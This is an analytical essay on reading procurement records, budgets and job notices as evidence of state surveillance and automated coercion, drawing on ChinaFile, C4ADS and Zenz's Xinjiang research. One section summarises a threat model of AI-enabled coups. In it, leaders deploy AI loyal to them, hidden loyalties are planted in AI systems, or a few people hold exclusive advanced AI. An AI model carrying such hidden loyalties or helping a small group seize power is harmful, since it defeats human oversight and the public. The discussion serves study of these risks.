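# Public procurement records as evidence that a state is automating domestic coercion

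## Why rulers depend on those who use force, and what purchase records can show

Public procurement is the buying of goods and services by government bodies. It produces records such as budgets, invitations to bid, announcements of winning companies and accounts of money spent. Police forces, border guards and prisons buy vehicles, cameras and tear gas through much the same channels as schools use for their supplies. Some of these records are public even in countries that publish little else about their security services. Researchers have used them to study how states watch and control their own populations, most famously in Xinjiang, a region of north-west China.

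Governments have always needed people to carry out coercion, that is, to use or threaten force against those they rule. If machines could do this work, a government might stop needing obedient police and soldiers, and its procurement records might reveal the change. Whether they would depends on why obedience matters so much to rulers and on which part of a purchase each kind of record captures.

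### The bargain between a ruler and the armed forces

In *The Politics of Authoritarian Rule* (2012), Svolik asks, among other things, why soldiers run some dictatorships and not others. The chapter on this question, *Moral Hazard in Authoritarian Repression and the Origins of Military Dictatorships*, opens with the philosopher David Hume's remark that a despot might drive ordinary subjects "like brute beasts" but had to lead his own guards "like men, by their opinion". Economists use the term "moral hazard" for the problem that arises when an employer cannot fully control someone hired to do a job. Here the employer is the ruler and the job is repression, and the people hired to do it can use the same tools against the ruler.

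A dictator shuts most people out of power and must deter them from challenging the arrangement. *Contracting on Violence* (Svolik, 2013) argues that only the military can defeat mass, organised and potentially violent opposition, and that soldiers, knowing this, use their position to extract institutional concessions. Svolik wrote in a summary for The American Prospect (2012) that soldiers try to keep their privileges after the danger passes, so many dictators inherit a politically powerful army, as Hosni Mubarak did in Egypt and Bashar al-Assad in Syria.

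This leads to an old worry that a guardian strong enough to protect the ruler is also strong enough to replace the ruler. McMahon and Slantchev (2015), in *The Guardianship Dilemma*, built a small mathematical model of that worry and found the worry incomplete. In the model, a ruler appoints a general and gives the general military resources. The general stays loyal or attempts a coup. Whoever then commands the forces has to beat a threat from outside the government, and the model treats a foreign army and a domestic uprising the same way. The chance that a force with resources *m* and competence *θ* beats an opponent with resources *n* is *θm*/(*θm* + *n*).

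A loyal general who beats the threat keeps a benefit *b*, somewhere between 0 and 1. A general who takes over and then beats the threat gets 1. Defeat brings 0, and attempting a coup costs *c* whatever happens. Write *p* for the chance of beating the ruler's own defences and *q* for the chance of beating the outside threat. Loyalty is then worth *qb* and a coup is worth *pq* − *c*, so a coup pays when

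*q*(*p* − *b*) > *c*.

Suppose that *p* is 0.75, *b* is 0.5 and *c* is 0.1. If the threat is weak and the general would beat it three times in four, the left side is about 0.19 and the general does better by staging a coup. If the threat is grave and the general would beat it only one time in three, the left side is about 0.08 and the general does better by staying loyal. Seizing power is worth less when the general will probably lose it to the threat. McMahon and Slantchev conclude that serious threats make armies more loyal when the ruler understands those threats. The ruler is at risk when the army knows more about the threat than he or she does, because a ruler who overestimates the danger may equip a force that has little to fear from anyone else.

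Rulers can reduce the risk of a coup by paying soldiers more or by keeping them weaker, but higher pay is expensive and weaker soldiers offer less protection. Machines are attractive because they gain nothing from a coup. A ruler who relied on them would not have to bargain with soldiers, but might still have to bargain with whoever controlled the machines.

The bargain extends beyond armies. *Preventive Repression*, an article in the American Political Science Review, models the relationship between a ruler and the security agencies that stop threats from forming. It finds that opportunities for corruption weaken the ruler's hold because they distort the agencies' incentives.

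### When soldiers refuse

Soldiers can endanger a ruler as much by standing aside as by staging a coup. During protests in Madagascar in October 2025, a colonel in an army unit called CAPSAT told other soldiers not to accept orders "to shoot at your friends", Africanews' *Madagascar* (2025) reported. Within days President Andry Rajoelina had fled the country. DW's *Madagascar* (2025) reported that CAPSAT, which is not a front-line combat unit, runs personnel, logistics and technical services, and that its support for an earlier revolt had brought Rajoelina to power in 2009.

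How typical is Madagascar? *Durable, Fickle, or Irrelevant?* (Katz 2026) quotes the historian Crane Brinton's sweeping claim that no government has ever fallen to attackers without first losing control of its armed forces or the ability to use them effectively. The statistical evidence points the same way but is much weaker. *Why Civil Resistance Works* (Stephan and Chenoweth 2008) covers 323 violent and nonviolent campaigns from 1900 to 2006, most of which aimed to remove a regime, end an occupation or secede. It counts as defections only large-scale failures by security forces to carry out orders, not individual desertions. Among campaigns that faced a violent crackdown, defections multiplied the odds of success by about 4.4. Among nonviolent campaigns alone the figure was 46.5, which means that a campaign with otherwise even odds would, with defections, succeed about 46 times for every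 failure.

That second figure comes from only 94 campaigns, so its size is not very reliable. More seriously, for both figures, the data do not record the order of events within a campaign. Soldiers may have abandoned rulers who were already losing, and Stephan and Chenoweth say their design cannot establish causation. They also acknowledge that the data omit movements that were crushed early. Defections occurred in about 52 percent of the successful nonviolent campaigns, so nearly half succeeded without one.

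The wider research programme is now disputed. The web page for *Why Civil Resistance Works* (Chenoweth and Stephan, 2011) lists an erratum and corrected tables updated in April 2026. In *How Strong Is the Evidence for Peaceful Resistance?*, Crabtree and Holbein (2026) reanalysed the book's evidence and found misreported results, along with estimates that do not hold under modest changes to the statistical model. They challenge the claim that peaceful campaigns outperform violent ones. Defections could still matter even if that claim is wrong, but the defection ratios come from the same line of work, so it would be rash to rely on their exact values.

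*Mass Protests and the Military* (Croissant, Kuehn and Eschenauer, 2018) identifies 40 cases between 1946 and 2014 in which mostly peaceful crowds demanded a dictator's departure, the police could not contain them, and the army was the last resort. The army used large-scale violence against the protesters in 19 cases. In 15 it declined to do so or sided with the protesters, and in six it staged a coup. The army therefore failed the ruler in 21 of the 40 cases, and only two of those 21 rulers were still in office a year later.

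Rulers whose armies obeyed them often lost power too. Of the 19 whose armies attacked the crowds, 12 had gone within a year, most often because of pressure from inside the regime. Poland's army and police put down a shipyard workers' uprising in 1970, but the party leader Władysław Gomułka's own colleagues then pushed him out, which perfectly obedient machines would not have prevented. Croissant and colleagues also cite figures showing that nonviolent mass protest removed 7 percent of all autocratic leaders who fell between 1950 and 2012, while coups by soldiers or other insiders removed a third. A ruler who took those figures seriously might want reliable machines to guard the palace before using them against protesters.

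This human check seems to have weakened already, mostly without robots. An analysis by Ida Rudolfsen and Marianne Dahl on allAfrica (2026) finds that protests leading to regime change had their heyday between 1980 and 2011, and the *Nonviolent Action Lab* at Harvard's Ash Center estimates that about 90 percent of mass movements for democracy have been defeated since 2010. Foreign troops are an older substitute for loyal soldiers and, like machines, let a government use force without its own soldiers' consent. *Inside the 24-hour mutiny that threatened Niger's ruling junta* (Asadu, 2026) reports that when young soldiers in Niger mutinied in August 2026, loyalist forces beat them back with the help of Russian troops.

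Democracies also rely on the possibility that people ordered to use force might refuse, though their laws may handle such refusals badly. *The Generals' Constitution in Extremis* (Maurer 2025) describes the legal confusion that would follow if a senior American commander defied an apparently lawful presidential order to use force in ways that might violate civil liberties at home.

### What a machine changes

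In *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), a report from the research organisation Forethought, Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar argue that advanced AI could remove this dependence altogether. Seizing power has so far required the cooperation of many people, such as soldiers, officials and engineers. AI systems able to do their jobs would let a small group, or one person, seize power without them. The report describes three routes. Leaders could deploy AI systems built to be loyal to them personally. Someone could plant a secret loyalty in systems that others then deploy. Or a few people could keep exclusive access to AI far more capable than anyone else's.

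Purchase records are most likely to reveal openly loyal systems, since a government that replaces its soldiers has to get the replacements from somewhere. They would not reveal a secret loyalty, because it would leave the invoice unchanged. History supports the premise that rulers have needed people to use force for them. Whether machines can replace those people is a forecast that counts of past protests cannot settle.

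Machines still need people to charge, repair, update and command them, which is one reason to doubt the forecast. CAPSAT's part in Madagascar suggests that the staff who run the stores can be as dangerous to a president as infantry. But a ruler can choose, pay and watch fifty technicians far more easily than fifty thousand police. The forecast therefore depends largely on how many people can still stop a given machine.

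*Loyalty-replacing automation* means buying machines so that a state can use force at home without the consent of the police or soldiers who could have refused. *Routine modernisation* means buying new equipment to save money, cut crime or protect officers, while the same people still decide and act. Both definitions depend partly on purpose, and officials seldom write an improper purpose into a contract. An outsider can hope to establish only a machine's effect, and there are three effects to distinguish.

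A machine may help an officer identify suspects. *Researchers Detail How AI Systems Can Enable Authoritarianism* (Bernard, 2026) summarises a study by Jeba Sania, Marta Ziosi and Fazl Barez of six AI systems, including the facial-recognition vans used by 13 British police forces. The software suggests a match, and an officer decides whether to stop the person. The van is a sensing system, meaning equipment that watches, identifies or predicts but cannot itself apply force.

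A machine may save officers work. The same study covers number-plate cameras from the American company Flock Safety, which log passing cars so that officers don't have to stand at the roadside and write the numbers down. The cameras reduce the number of people needed for surveillance, but whoever is sent to make an arrest can still refuse.

A machine may also remove an officer's power to refuse. For example, software could fire tear-gas launchers on the roofs around a public square when a crowd crosses a line. Each launcher is a force-capable system, a machine that can restrain, injure or kill. In this example it operates without human authorisation, the requirement that a person approve each use of force. Nobody asks the line units, the police and soldiers who would otherwise face the crowd in person, to fire, so they have no order to refuse.

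If an officer in a control room must press a button before an automated system acts, someone can still refuse, but one officer may hold the power that a hundred held before. Saving labour can in this way gradually remove the people who could have refused, and a single purchase may not show how far this has gone. Requiring a person's approval can also be a weak check. Lavender, a system the Israeli military uses to identify suspected militants, lets its users act on recommendations without significant human review, according to the study that Bernard describes.

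Surveillance is the case most likely to mislead an analyst. Moscow's metro has a facial-recognition payment system called Sfera, and Bernard reports that police have used it to identify people who attended earlier anti-government protests and arrest them before the next one. Officers still make those arrests and could refuse to. But if the arrests prevent a protest, soldiers are never ordered to fire on it. Sfera may therefore protect a ruler from refusal without replacing anyone, so cameras are not proof that a state is using automation to replace people whose loyalty it needs.

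### Following a purchase from budget to use

Suppose a provincial police department decides to buy forty of those launchers. The first trace is a line in the budget, which records planned spending. It will probably give a total under a heading like "public security equipment", without mentioning launchers. A year or more later, the government's final accounts, which report actual spending, may confirm that the department spent the money, usually under an equally broad heading.

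The next document is the tender notice, a public invitation to bid. It is often the most informative document about automation, because bidders need to know what to offer. It may give the number of launchers, their range, the software they must connect to and sometimes whether an operator has to confirm each shot. But it records only what the department wants to buy, and the department can still cancel or run out of money.

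The award notice then names the winning company and usually gives the price. It is better evidence than the tender that the state is committed to the purchase, though it often gives less technical detail. Researchers can use the company's name to find its product brochures and, if it is a listed firm, its disclosures to investors.

Delivery is harder to see because many agencies publish nothing after the award, though some publish a certificate of acceptance. If the launchers come from abroad, they may appear in export licences, customs data or an arms transfer database. A seller's annual report may mention the order, or include it only in a regional sales figure.

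Purchasing records show little about whether or how equipment is used. A repeat order for gas cartridges suggests that someone is firing them, or that the old stock has expired. Standing orders and software settings determine whether an officer must approve each shot, and the department can change both after delivery without buying anything. Finding out how the equipment is used takes witnesses, court files or leaked manuals.

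The gaps that Sania, Ziosi and Barez found in the six systems they studied only partly fit this picture. Information was scarcest on design, development and testing, and it was also missing on oversight and safeguards for three systems (Sfera, Lavender and the policing platform used in Xinjiang). But secrecy did not depend only on the type of government. Bernard notes that the researchers could learn more about the technical make-up of the Xinjiang platform than about Flock's number-plate reader, whose details a private company controls.

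If the department's tender for the launchers called for firing without an operator's approval, that would be strong evidence that the department wanted to be able to bypass its own officers. A tender that called for an approval button, or did not mention one, would leave the question open, because what matters is whether the launchers need approval to fire on the day of the protest.

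## How tender notices are turned into evidence

A tender for launchers that fire without an operator would be easy to interpret but hard to find, because nobody labels notices as politically revealing. Researchers first have to build a dataset, and how they build it limits what they can conclude.

*State of Surveillance* (2020), from the US-based online magazine ChinaFile, is a good example because the researchers published their method in detail. The study examines how Chinese authorities were equipping themselves to watch public places. Reporting on the ground in China had become difficult, so the researchers relied mainly on procurement notices.

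### From a website to a dataset

The notices came from the Chinese Government Procurement Network, a website where state and Communist Party offices advertise for goods and services. A typical notice gives the kind of equipment, the planned spending and the rules for bidding. Companies acting as middlemen manage the bidding for the buyers, post the notices and write any accompanying documents.

Jessica Batke and Mareike Ohlberg, who explain the method for ChinaFile, describe two lists of keywords. The first named surveillance devices, such as "facial recognition camera", and government programmes, such as Project Sharp Eyes, a national campaign begun in 2015 to cover all "key public spaces" with video cameras. The second named purchasers: police bureaus, the Party's politics and law commissions, offices that handle citizens' petitions, and the local government and Party offices above them.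 A search for police alone would have been too narrow, since nine state and Party bodies issued the policy behind Sharp Eyes, as ChinaFile's *The Surveillance Bureaucracy* explains.

A notice had to contain a term from each list, and the purchaser term had to be in the field for the buyer's name, so a hospital that mentioned the police in its tender did not count as a police buyer.

The search produced 76,375 notices from June 2004 to May 2020, but a single purchase could account for several of them. One camera system could appear first as an invitation to bid, again when the buyer changed the terms, and a third time when the buyer announced the winner. Other notices led to no purchase. The researchers therefore made a second dataset of 22,061 award notices, which may still contain a few duplicates. Dividing the second number by the first gives 29 percent, but this does not measure the share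 of plans that went ahead, because the full set counts some plans more than once and some offices never post the result or later take it down.

The keyword *ping'an*, which means "peaceful" or "safe", caused particular trouble because it appears both in the Chinese name of Safe Cities, a surveillance programme that began in 2003, and in many place names. An order for desks from a police station in a town called Ping'an could therefore match both lists. The researchers kept the keyword because dropping it would have excluded many genuine surveillance purchases, but they often used narrower searches for their published figures.

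The researchers used a computer program to extract the budget from each notice, but it sometimes failed, so a total based on the program alone would leave out an unknown number of contracts. They were stricter in case studies of local spending, where they counted only notices with a keyword in the title, replaced *ping'an* with five longer phrases such as "safe city" and "safe campus", and read individual documents to find missing prices. They also chose places with at least 50 notices and fairly complete price information. This made the local totals more accurate but favoured places that bought a lot and published their purchases.

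### What the counts show

ChinaFile found that authorities in at least 998 counties, a third of China's total, bought surveillance equipment in 2019. A county needed only one award to be counted, so the figure measures how widely the equipment had spread, not how much any county had.

The growth figure is less secure. ChinaFile's *Key Takeaways* reports that surveillance notices rose by nearly 1,900 percent from 2010 to 2019. Offices may have bought much more, or they may have started posting more of what they bought. When surveillance notices dipped around the start of 2020, the researchers compared them with notices of every kind. Those had dipped too, probably in part because of the pandemic, so the researchers thought the fall unlikely to reflect a change in surveillance itself. A rise in surveillance notices needs the same comparison before it can be treated as a rise in buying.

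Notices from 2016 to 2020 that mentioned Sharp Eyes led to more than 14 billion yuan (about $2.1 billion) of spending, or roughly ten yuan for each person in China. This total is a minimum because it leaves out other surveillance programmes and any contracts that never appeared on the website. ChinaFile's *Budgeting for Surveillance* cites a central government plan under which 250 model cities would put 10 billion yuan into Sharp Eyes over the same years. The two amounts cover different places, but they are close enough to suggest that the notices captured a substantial part of the programme.

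Counting notices that mention a technology can overstate or understate its use. One award notice used the phrase "human face" in 2009, while about 350 did in 2018 and 470 in 2019. But when Chongxin county in Gansu province wanted nearly 400 new cameras in 2019, it listed only five as compatible with facial recognition, three for the bus station and two for a temple popular with tourists. Counts can also miss cameras used for automated surveillance because, as ChinaFile's *Cameras and Software* points out, police can run automated analysis on pictures from an ordinary camera if the resolution is good enough.

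The most important finding for the control of coercion is that the systems remained largely unconnected. More than 8,500 agencies appeared as buyers in the roughly 22,000 award notices, an average of fewer than three awards each. They contracted separately, and no single database held all the country's surveillance data. A system that tracked someone well in one county might lose track of that person once they left. Officials knew this and were trying to fix it. Beijing, for example, wanted a platform that could share video from some 200,000 cameras, with room for a million. A tender for software to connect two systems is good evidence that they were not yet connected.

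Most of the buyers were local police bureaus. A ruler who feared that local police might refuse orders would have had little reason to let them control the new equipment, so this pattern looks much more like routine modernisation than an attempt to do without them. The pattern is not conclusive, since a later project could move control of the cameras to the capital.

### What the attachments add

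About 7,000 of the notices, roughly one in eleven, came with attached documents, some of them hundreds of pages long. Most attachments mainly list goods or set out bidding rules, but several hundred notices explain at length why an office wanted the equipment. These explanations are more useful than the counts, because even a large number of camera orders doesn't show what the cameras were for.

A single notice can contain details that a count of notices would leave out. Xiqiao is a township of roughly 300,000 people in the southern province of Guangdong. In July 2019 its Comprehensive Management, Petitioning, and Stability Maintenance Office invited bids for a "portrait perception network", including 300 cameras that would work with facial-recognition software, lights, poles and rented fibre-optic cable.

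The attachment also sets out the officials' reasoning. In the passage that appears in ChinaFile's *Xiqiao Township's Hierarchy of Human Needs*, they traced violence and robbery to interactions among individuals. They then sorted public places by the needs that bring people there. Four needs were basic (food, clothing, housing and transport) and five concerned quality of life, including healthcare and entertainment. They also classified places by how easily a camera could get a clear picture of a face. Security checkpoints were "core" points because people line up there in single file. Hospitals and shopping malls, where crowds move in all directions, were "key" points, and pavements were "auxiliary".

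ChinaFile worked out that this would give police ten chances to photograph a tourist's face between the bus station and the statue at the summit of the local mountain. Earlier notices showed that the township had been buying cameras since 2006 and aimed to have at least 1,400. In one document, the planners hoped for a "breakthrough in addressing the difficult problem of how to control people".

The planners wanted to control residents and visitors. Nothing in ChinaFile's account suggests that they doubted their own police, or that they wanted the cameras to do more than send pictures to a larger monitoring system. In 2016, a district of the city of Jinan similarly asked for a system that would detect vehicles entering the area for the first time and automatically text a warning to police. An officer would still have to read the text and decide what to do. If an office did want machines because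 its officers were unreliable, and said so in writing, a researcher would probably find the statement in an attachment of this kind.

The middlemen who write attachments may copy from earlier tenders or from national policy. Two counties in Gansu used identical language to describe a system that would give everyone it captured a daily risk score, and officials in many places repeated the same warning about people who "cross jurisdictions to band together". Ten attachments with the same paragraph are therefore closer to one piece of evidence than to ten. Xiqiao was ahead of most of the country in its use of surveillance, so its reasoning may not be typical.

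Tender notices vary widely in how much detail they give. Reuters analysed 50 tenders for software known as "one person, one file", which sorts images by the person in them. Some buyers listed the software as one item in a long purchase list, while others described in detail how they would use it (Taipei Times, 2022).

### A wider search in the borderlands

The ChinaFile data stop in May 2020 and include only 176 notices from Xinjiang. *Monitoring the Frontier* (Kondi, 2026), a report published in September 2026 by the Washington research group C4ADS, partly fills both gaps. It uses government and company records to trace who supplies digital surveillance in Xinjiang, Tibet, Inner Mongolia and Hong Kong.

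*How China surveils the "Five Poisons"* (Tatlow and Feng, 2026) reports a search of 346,298 procurement records. It lists 165,940 from Inner Mongolia, 112,077 from Xinjiang, 41,729 from Tibet, 5,880 from Hong Kong and 21,572 from the Xinjiang Production and Construction Corps, a paramilitary body that also runs businesses and governs part of the region. The five figures add up to 900 more than the stated total, so one of them probably contains a small error.

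ChinaFile's 76,375 notices had already been filtered, while this dataset's 346,298 records are all those Kondi searched, so the two totals are not directly comparable. According to Introvigne (2026), in *The Paper Trail of Repression*, Kondi searched for 165 Chinese terms, among them "facial recognition", "biometrics" and "big data". Because a single term might turn up in a tender for school computers or traffic lights, Kondi flagged only records that contained at least two. In Xinjiang this left 368 contracts, or about three in every thousand records.

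Police bureaus were the listed buyers in 55 of those 368 contracts, or 15 percent. Kondi calls the police the primary buyers of surveillance equipment across the four regions. That may be true if no other kind of agency bought as much, but most of the flagged contracts in Xinjiang had other buyers. Searching without a list of purchasers makes it possible to find them. A separate C4ADS (2026) report on data centres describes a 2024 contract for a vocational school run by the Corps, where equipment including facial-recognition hardware tracks students' movements, meals and compliance with curfew. ChinaFile's purchaser filter would probably have excluded a school.

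Kondi also found that the police were buying biometric systems that use AI, mostly through Chinese distributors, especially the three largest telecommunications companies. Manufacturers under US sanctions, such as Hikvision and Uniview, still made much of the equipment. Foreign firms were still suppliers too. Tatlow and Feng report that the Hong Kong police paid a Hong Kong subsidiary of the French company Thales more than $10 million in 2021 and 2023 for systems that identify people by palm print and fingerprint.

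Comparisons between the regions are less reliable. The Inner Mongolian records cover about twelve years and the Xinjiang records less than five, so Inner Mongolia has more records in total, even though Xinjiang has about 2,000 a month to Inner Mongolia's 1,100. Kondi warns that regional comparisons are only "indicative", partly because officials may keep the most sensitive contracts off public websites.

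### False inclusions and missed contracts

Any filter lets in some irrelevant notices and leaves out some relevant ones. Suppose a province posts 10,000 notices, of which 200 are for surveillance equipment. A rule that requires one keyword catches 180 of those 200 but also flags 490 irrelevant notices. A rule that requires two keywords flags 49 irrelevant notices but catches 120 of the 200.

| Rule | Notices flagged | Genuine contracts | False inclusions | Contracts missed |
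|---|---|---|---|---|
| One keyword | 670 | 180 | 490 | 20 |
| Two keywords | 169 | 120 | 49 | 80 |

Requiring two keywords instead of one raises the share of flagged notices that are genuine from 27 to 71 percent, but it misses four times as many contracts. The two-keyword total of 169 is close to the true figure of 200 only because the false matches partly offset the missed contracts.

False inclusions are easier to correct than missed contracts. A researcher can read all 169 flagged notices in a few days and remove the 49 that don't belong. The 80 missed contracts are among 9,831 unflagged notices, so a random sample of 100 would contain fewer than one on average.

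Missed contracts matter most when a researcher is looking for something rare or something the search terms don't cover. For a sister project on message control, ChinaFile searched the same website with different keywords and obtained only about 3,100 notices. Both *State of Surveillance* and *Monitoring the Frontier* used terms for surveillance. A police department could order automatic tear-gas launchers in a notice that contained none of those terms, and the order would then appear in neither dataset. As expected from those terms, the main findings of both studies concern sensing systems, and the absence of armed machines from those findings is almost no evidence that China isn't buying them. To look for such machines, researchers would have to search the original websites again with terms for launchers, armed robots and remote triggers.

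Researchers could also select contracts by seller instead of by keyword. This works best when the winning company also makes the product. According to ChinaFile, surveillance contracts usually go to a third party that buys the equipment and passes it on, so the maker's name seldom appears outside the attachments.

### From intention to working equipment

Even a perfectly filtered set of tender notices shows only what officials asked for, and they may ask for things that do not work. *China's Military AI Wish List* (Probasco, Bresnick and McFaul, 2026) examines thousands of requests for proposals that the Chinese military published in 2023 and 2024. It treats them as a guide to the military's priorities and ambitions, and requests can show little more than that. In one notice from Liaoning province, the buyers demanded equipment that could recognise more than a hundred makes of car with 97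 percent certainty by day and 93 percent at night. Those figures show what the buyers hoped for, and Albert Fox Cahn, founder of the Surveillance Technology Oversight Project, told ChinaFile that companies competing for such contracts probably exaggerate how accurate their products are.

Readers of tender notices can easily mistake what officials want for what they can do. IAPP's *Chinese government bidding documents show scope of surveillance*, a short summary of a New York Times investigation, concludes from bidding records that the Chinese government "can use" people's appearance, devices and voices to track them. The records were agencies' requests for tools to do this. Some of those agencies may well have succeeded, but the requests alone do not establish that.

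An award notice also does not show that the equipment works. Human Rights Watch studied "Police Cloud" systems, which are supposed to combine data about citizens from many sources. Maya Wang, a senior researcher there, told ChinaFile that the organisation had documented the purchases but knew much less about whether anyone had combined the data.

The same doubt applies to more recent work. In *Digital Surveillance in Tibet*, Namgyal (2026) uses procurement records to describe a "highly integrated surveillance ecosystem" in Tibet and neighbouring areas, very different from the patchwork of 2020. Six more years of buying may have connected the systems, Tibet may have been ahead of other regions all along, or the contracts may describe connections that engineers never got to work. Someone would have to see the systems in use to know, and a database is harder to check than a launcher on a roof.

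A surveillance system can also gain capabilities after the original purchase. CNA's *Hong Kong rolls out AI facial recognition across CCTV network* (November 2026) reported that the police were adding AI to the city's cameras to monitor crowds, read licence plates and track criminal suspects. An analyst who had read only the original camera contracts could have underestimated what the network would later do.

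Even when a system works, its part in a particular arrest may be impossible to establish. In February 2020 Chinese authorities caught Xu Zhiyong, a civil rights advocate who had been in hiding for nearly two months. To avoid being tracked, Xu had stopped using a mobile phone, but sometimes went out to exercise or eat. Cameras or an informer may have given Xu away. Wang told ChinaFile that finding definitive proof in such cases was "like trying to find a needle in the sea".

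## What Xinjiang's tenders, budgets and job notices revealed

Public records seldom show how police caught a particular person, but a large detention system is harder to hide because officials have to pay for walls, guards and meals. Much of what outsiders know about the system in Xinjiang comes from the German researcher Adrian Zenz. He read tenders alongside government accounts, and studied job advertisements with James Leibold of La Trobe University in Australia.

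Most of the detainees were Uyghurs, a largely Muslim people who made up nearly half of the region's population in 2015. In 2014, after a series of deadly attacks by Uyghur militants, the authorities declared a "people's war on terror". In August 2016 Chen Quanguo, who had run Tibet for the Communist Party for five years, became Xinjiang's Party Secretary.

### What a spending total can show

On 1 February 2018 Xinjiang's government reported that its spending on domestic security had risen by 92.8 percent, from 30.05 billion yuan in 2016 to 57.95 billion in 2017. Zenz examined these figures in *China's Domestic Security Spending*, published in China Brief, a journal of the Jamestown Foundation, a research group in Washington. Spending per resident rose from 1,255 to 2,417 yuan, while the average for all provinces and regions rose only from 672 to 763.

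The timing of Xinjiang's spending doesn't fit the innocent explanation that the region was catching up because western China's police were poorly funded at the start of the century. Xinjiang was already spending slightly more per head than the average before 2009, and it spent twice the average from 2014 to 2016.

The total still does not show what the money was for, because China's domestic security heading covers police, prosecutors, courts and prisons, among other things. Hiring judges, buying cameras or building camps could each produce the same increase.

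### Testing the vocational-school claim

In August 2018 a United Nations committee cited reports that China had detained as many as a million people from Muslim minorities without trial. Hu Lianhe, a Party official, denied that re-education camps existed and said that people guilty of minor offences went to centres for vocational training. Xinjiang's governor, Shohrat Zakir, repeated the denial in October.

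Zenz checked this against the region's final accounts in China Brief's *Xinjiang’s Re-Education and Securitization Campaign*. Spending on vocational education fell between 2016 and 2017, just as large-scale camp building began, although opening a vast network of vocational schools should have raised it. Meanwhile, spending on five security lines rose by nearly 20 billion yuan, or 213 percent, which implies an increase from about 9 billion to about 29 billion. The five lines were stability management, detention centres, the justice system and two catch-all headings, "other public security" and "other domestic security".

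Zenz grouped those five budget lines because they paid for 98.9 percent of all security-related construction in ten counties with detailed accounts. But they also paid for other things. In the sampled counties, construction and other capital investment made up 71 percent of spending under the first catch-all heading and 67 percent under the second. Construction spending therefore probably rose by less than the 20 billion yuan increase in the five lines.

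Spending by category can distinguish the official account from the camp account in a way that total spending cannot. Both accounts predict more spending on security, since even a genuine school for offenders needs guards, but only the official account predicts much more spending on vocational education. In nine of the ten counties, vocational education received a total of 106.8 million yuan, of which only 4.7 million went to construction.

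Zenz used Qinghai, a province that has also had violent unrest among ethnic minorities, as a rough control. In 2017 Xinjiang spent just over half as much per head on vocational education as Qinghai, and more than three times the national average on its justice system. In China that system is separate from the courts and formerly oversaw "re-education through labour", a kind of detention that the government abolished in 2013. If accountants across China had simply moved training costs into security budgets, Qinghai's vocational spending should have looked low too. But Qinghai is only one province, and its unrest had been less deadly.

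The comparison within Xinjiang is more convincing. Zenz compared ten counties where Muslims made up at least 35 percent of the population with four where they made up less. In 2016, spending on the five security budget lines was 275 yuan per resident in the first group and 272 in the second. A year later, it was 1,191 and 349. If spending in the more heavily Muslim counties had followed the same trend as in the others, it would have reached about 352 yuan per resident, roughly 840 less than it did. Vocational spending in the more heavily Muslim counties rose by 0.4 percent.

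Four counties make a small comparison group. The counties may also have differed in how much violence had occurred there, so the figures can't show whether officials were responding to religion or to past attacks. Either way, very little of the extra money went to vocational schools.

Hu had also described the people in the centres as offenders. If the courts had dealt with them, Zenz reasoned, spending on courts and prosecutors should have grown. Instead, spending on prosecutors stagnated and spending on courts fell, even as spending on prisons doubled. Zenz concluded that few detainees were likely to have had a formal trial.

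This part of the argument is weaker, because courts can convict more people without spending more. Xinjiang had 1.5 percent of China's population but 20 percent of its arrests in 2017, according to official statistics cited in *Policing East Turkistan* (Carrdus 2023), an explainer for the Uyghur Human Rights Project. *The Patient Labor of Assimilation* (Grose) gives Human Rights Watch's count of 232,524 people formally sentenced there in 2017 and 2018. A flat court budget was evidently a poor guide to the number of convictions. Zenz may still have been right about the camps, since Grose describes neighbourhood and village committees sending people there without involving a court.

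The supposed training also made little difference to employment. According to official reports, 58,500 poor people found work in 2017, compared with 57,800 the year before. The reports did not mention the centres.

This evidence makes it very unlikely that the vocational education system built and ran the centres. It does not show what happened inside them. Police could have paid for sewing lessons out of a security budget, and the test would have missed them.

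### What the construction bids add

Tenders showed what some of the security money was for. In China Brief's *New Evidence for China's Political Re-Education Campaign in Xinjiang*, Zenz assembled 73 procurement and construction bids for re-education facilities, worth about 682 million yuan. Nearly all dated from March 2017 or later, and separate reports say mass detentions began at the end of that month.

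The Jamestown Foundation's *List of Government Bids Related to Re-Education Facilities* describes individual tenders. In June 2017 Maralbeshi county sought builders for "legal system training school no. 2", which was to include a police building, two prison buildings, a study building, living quarters for armed police, a hospital and a supermarket. A "correction and rehabilitation center" in Ruoqiang county sought 122 cameras that would leave "no dead angles", and a vocational centre in Qitai county needed 260 sets of special-police uniforms. Another centre wanted curtains, for 24,000 yuan, and the city of Khotan requested 900 smartphones so that people in re-education could talk to their relatives.

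The way officials described the centres is often better evidence than the equipment, because a school in a violent region might also want a wall and cameras. In the bid for a vocational skills centre in Karamay, officials wrote that the city needed to re-educate "key persons". Another bid, from Baghrash county, was for a vocational centre that also served as a base for "transformation through education", the official term for re-education. One design contract combined re-education with a vocational school on a site of 82,000 square metres, so some centres may have taught trades as well.

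Hiring notices for the centres support the same conclusion. Many required no degree, skill or teaching experience, and often stated a preference for applicants who had served in the army or the police.

The bids' total value is only about 3 percent of the 20 billion yuan increase, though several gave no price and Zenz says they reflect only a fraction of the construction. Besides the camps, Chen was building small police stations, about 7,500 by Zenz and Leibold's estimate. A tender in the city of Changji priced one station of about 80 square metres at 620,000 yuan. If that was typical, all 7,500 would have cost about 4.7 billion yuan, less than a quarter of the increase. This is a crude estimate because stations varied in size, but it leaves billions of yuan for other purposes.

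### Counting police job notices

Zenz and Leibold had started counting recruits before the spending figures came out. Xinjiang has advertised public jobs online since 2006, and *Xinjiang's Rapidly Evolving Security State* (2017) added up the security jobs advertised on hundreds of local websites. *Chen Quanguo*, published in China Brief in September 2017, extended the count.

The extended count excludes notices for fewer than 50 posts. To avoid counting a job twice, the researchers compared notices, checked the identification numbers that many posts carry, and excluded unfilled posts that an agency was advertising again. The figures omit the People's Armed Police, a paramilitary force, and the Ministry of State Security, which handles intelligence.

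| Period | Security posts advertised | What was new |
|---|---|---|
| 2006–2008 | 6,876 | Modest recruitment before the Urumqi riots of July 2009 |
| 2009–2011 | 15,841 | First local recruitment of heavily armed special police |
| 2012 | 11,559 | Police posts in villages, mostly in the Uyghur south |
| 2014 | More than 10,000 | First jobs watching video feeds |
| 2015 | 9,314 | New jobs monitoring the internet |
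| 2016 | 31,687 | Chen's small police stations |
| August 2016–July 2017 | 90,866 | Assistant police on a mass scale |

The last row overlaps with the one above it and, unlike the others, includes jobs with the Xinjiang Production and Construction Corps, but these differences are far too small to explain the jump.

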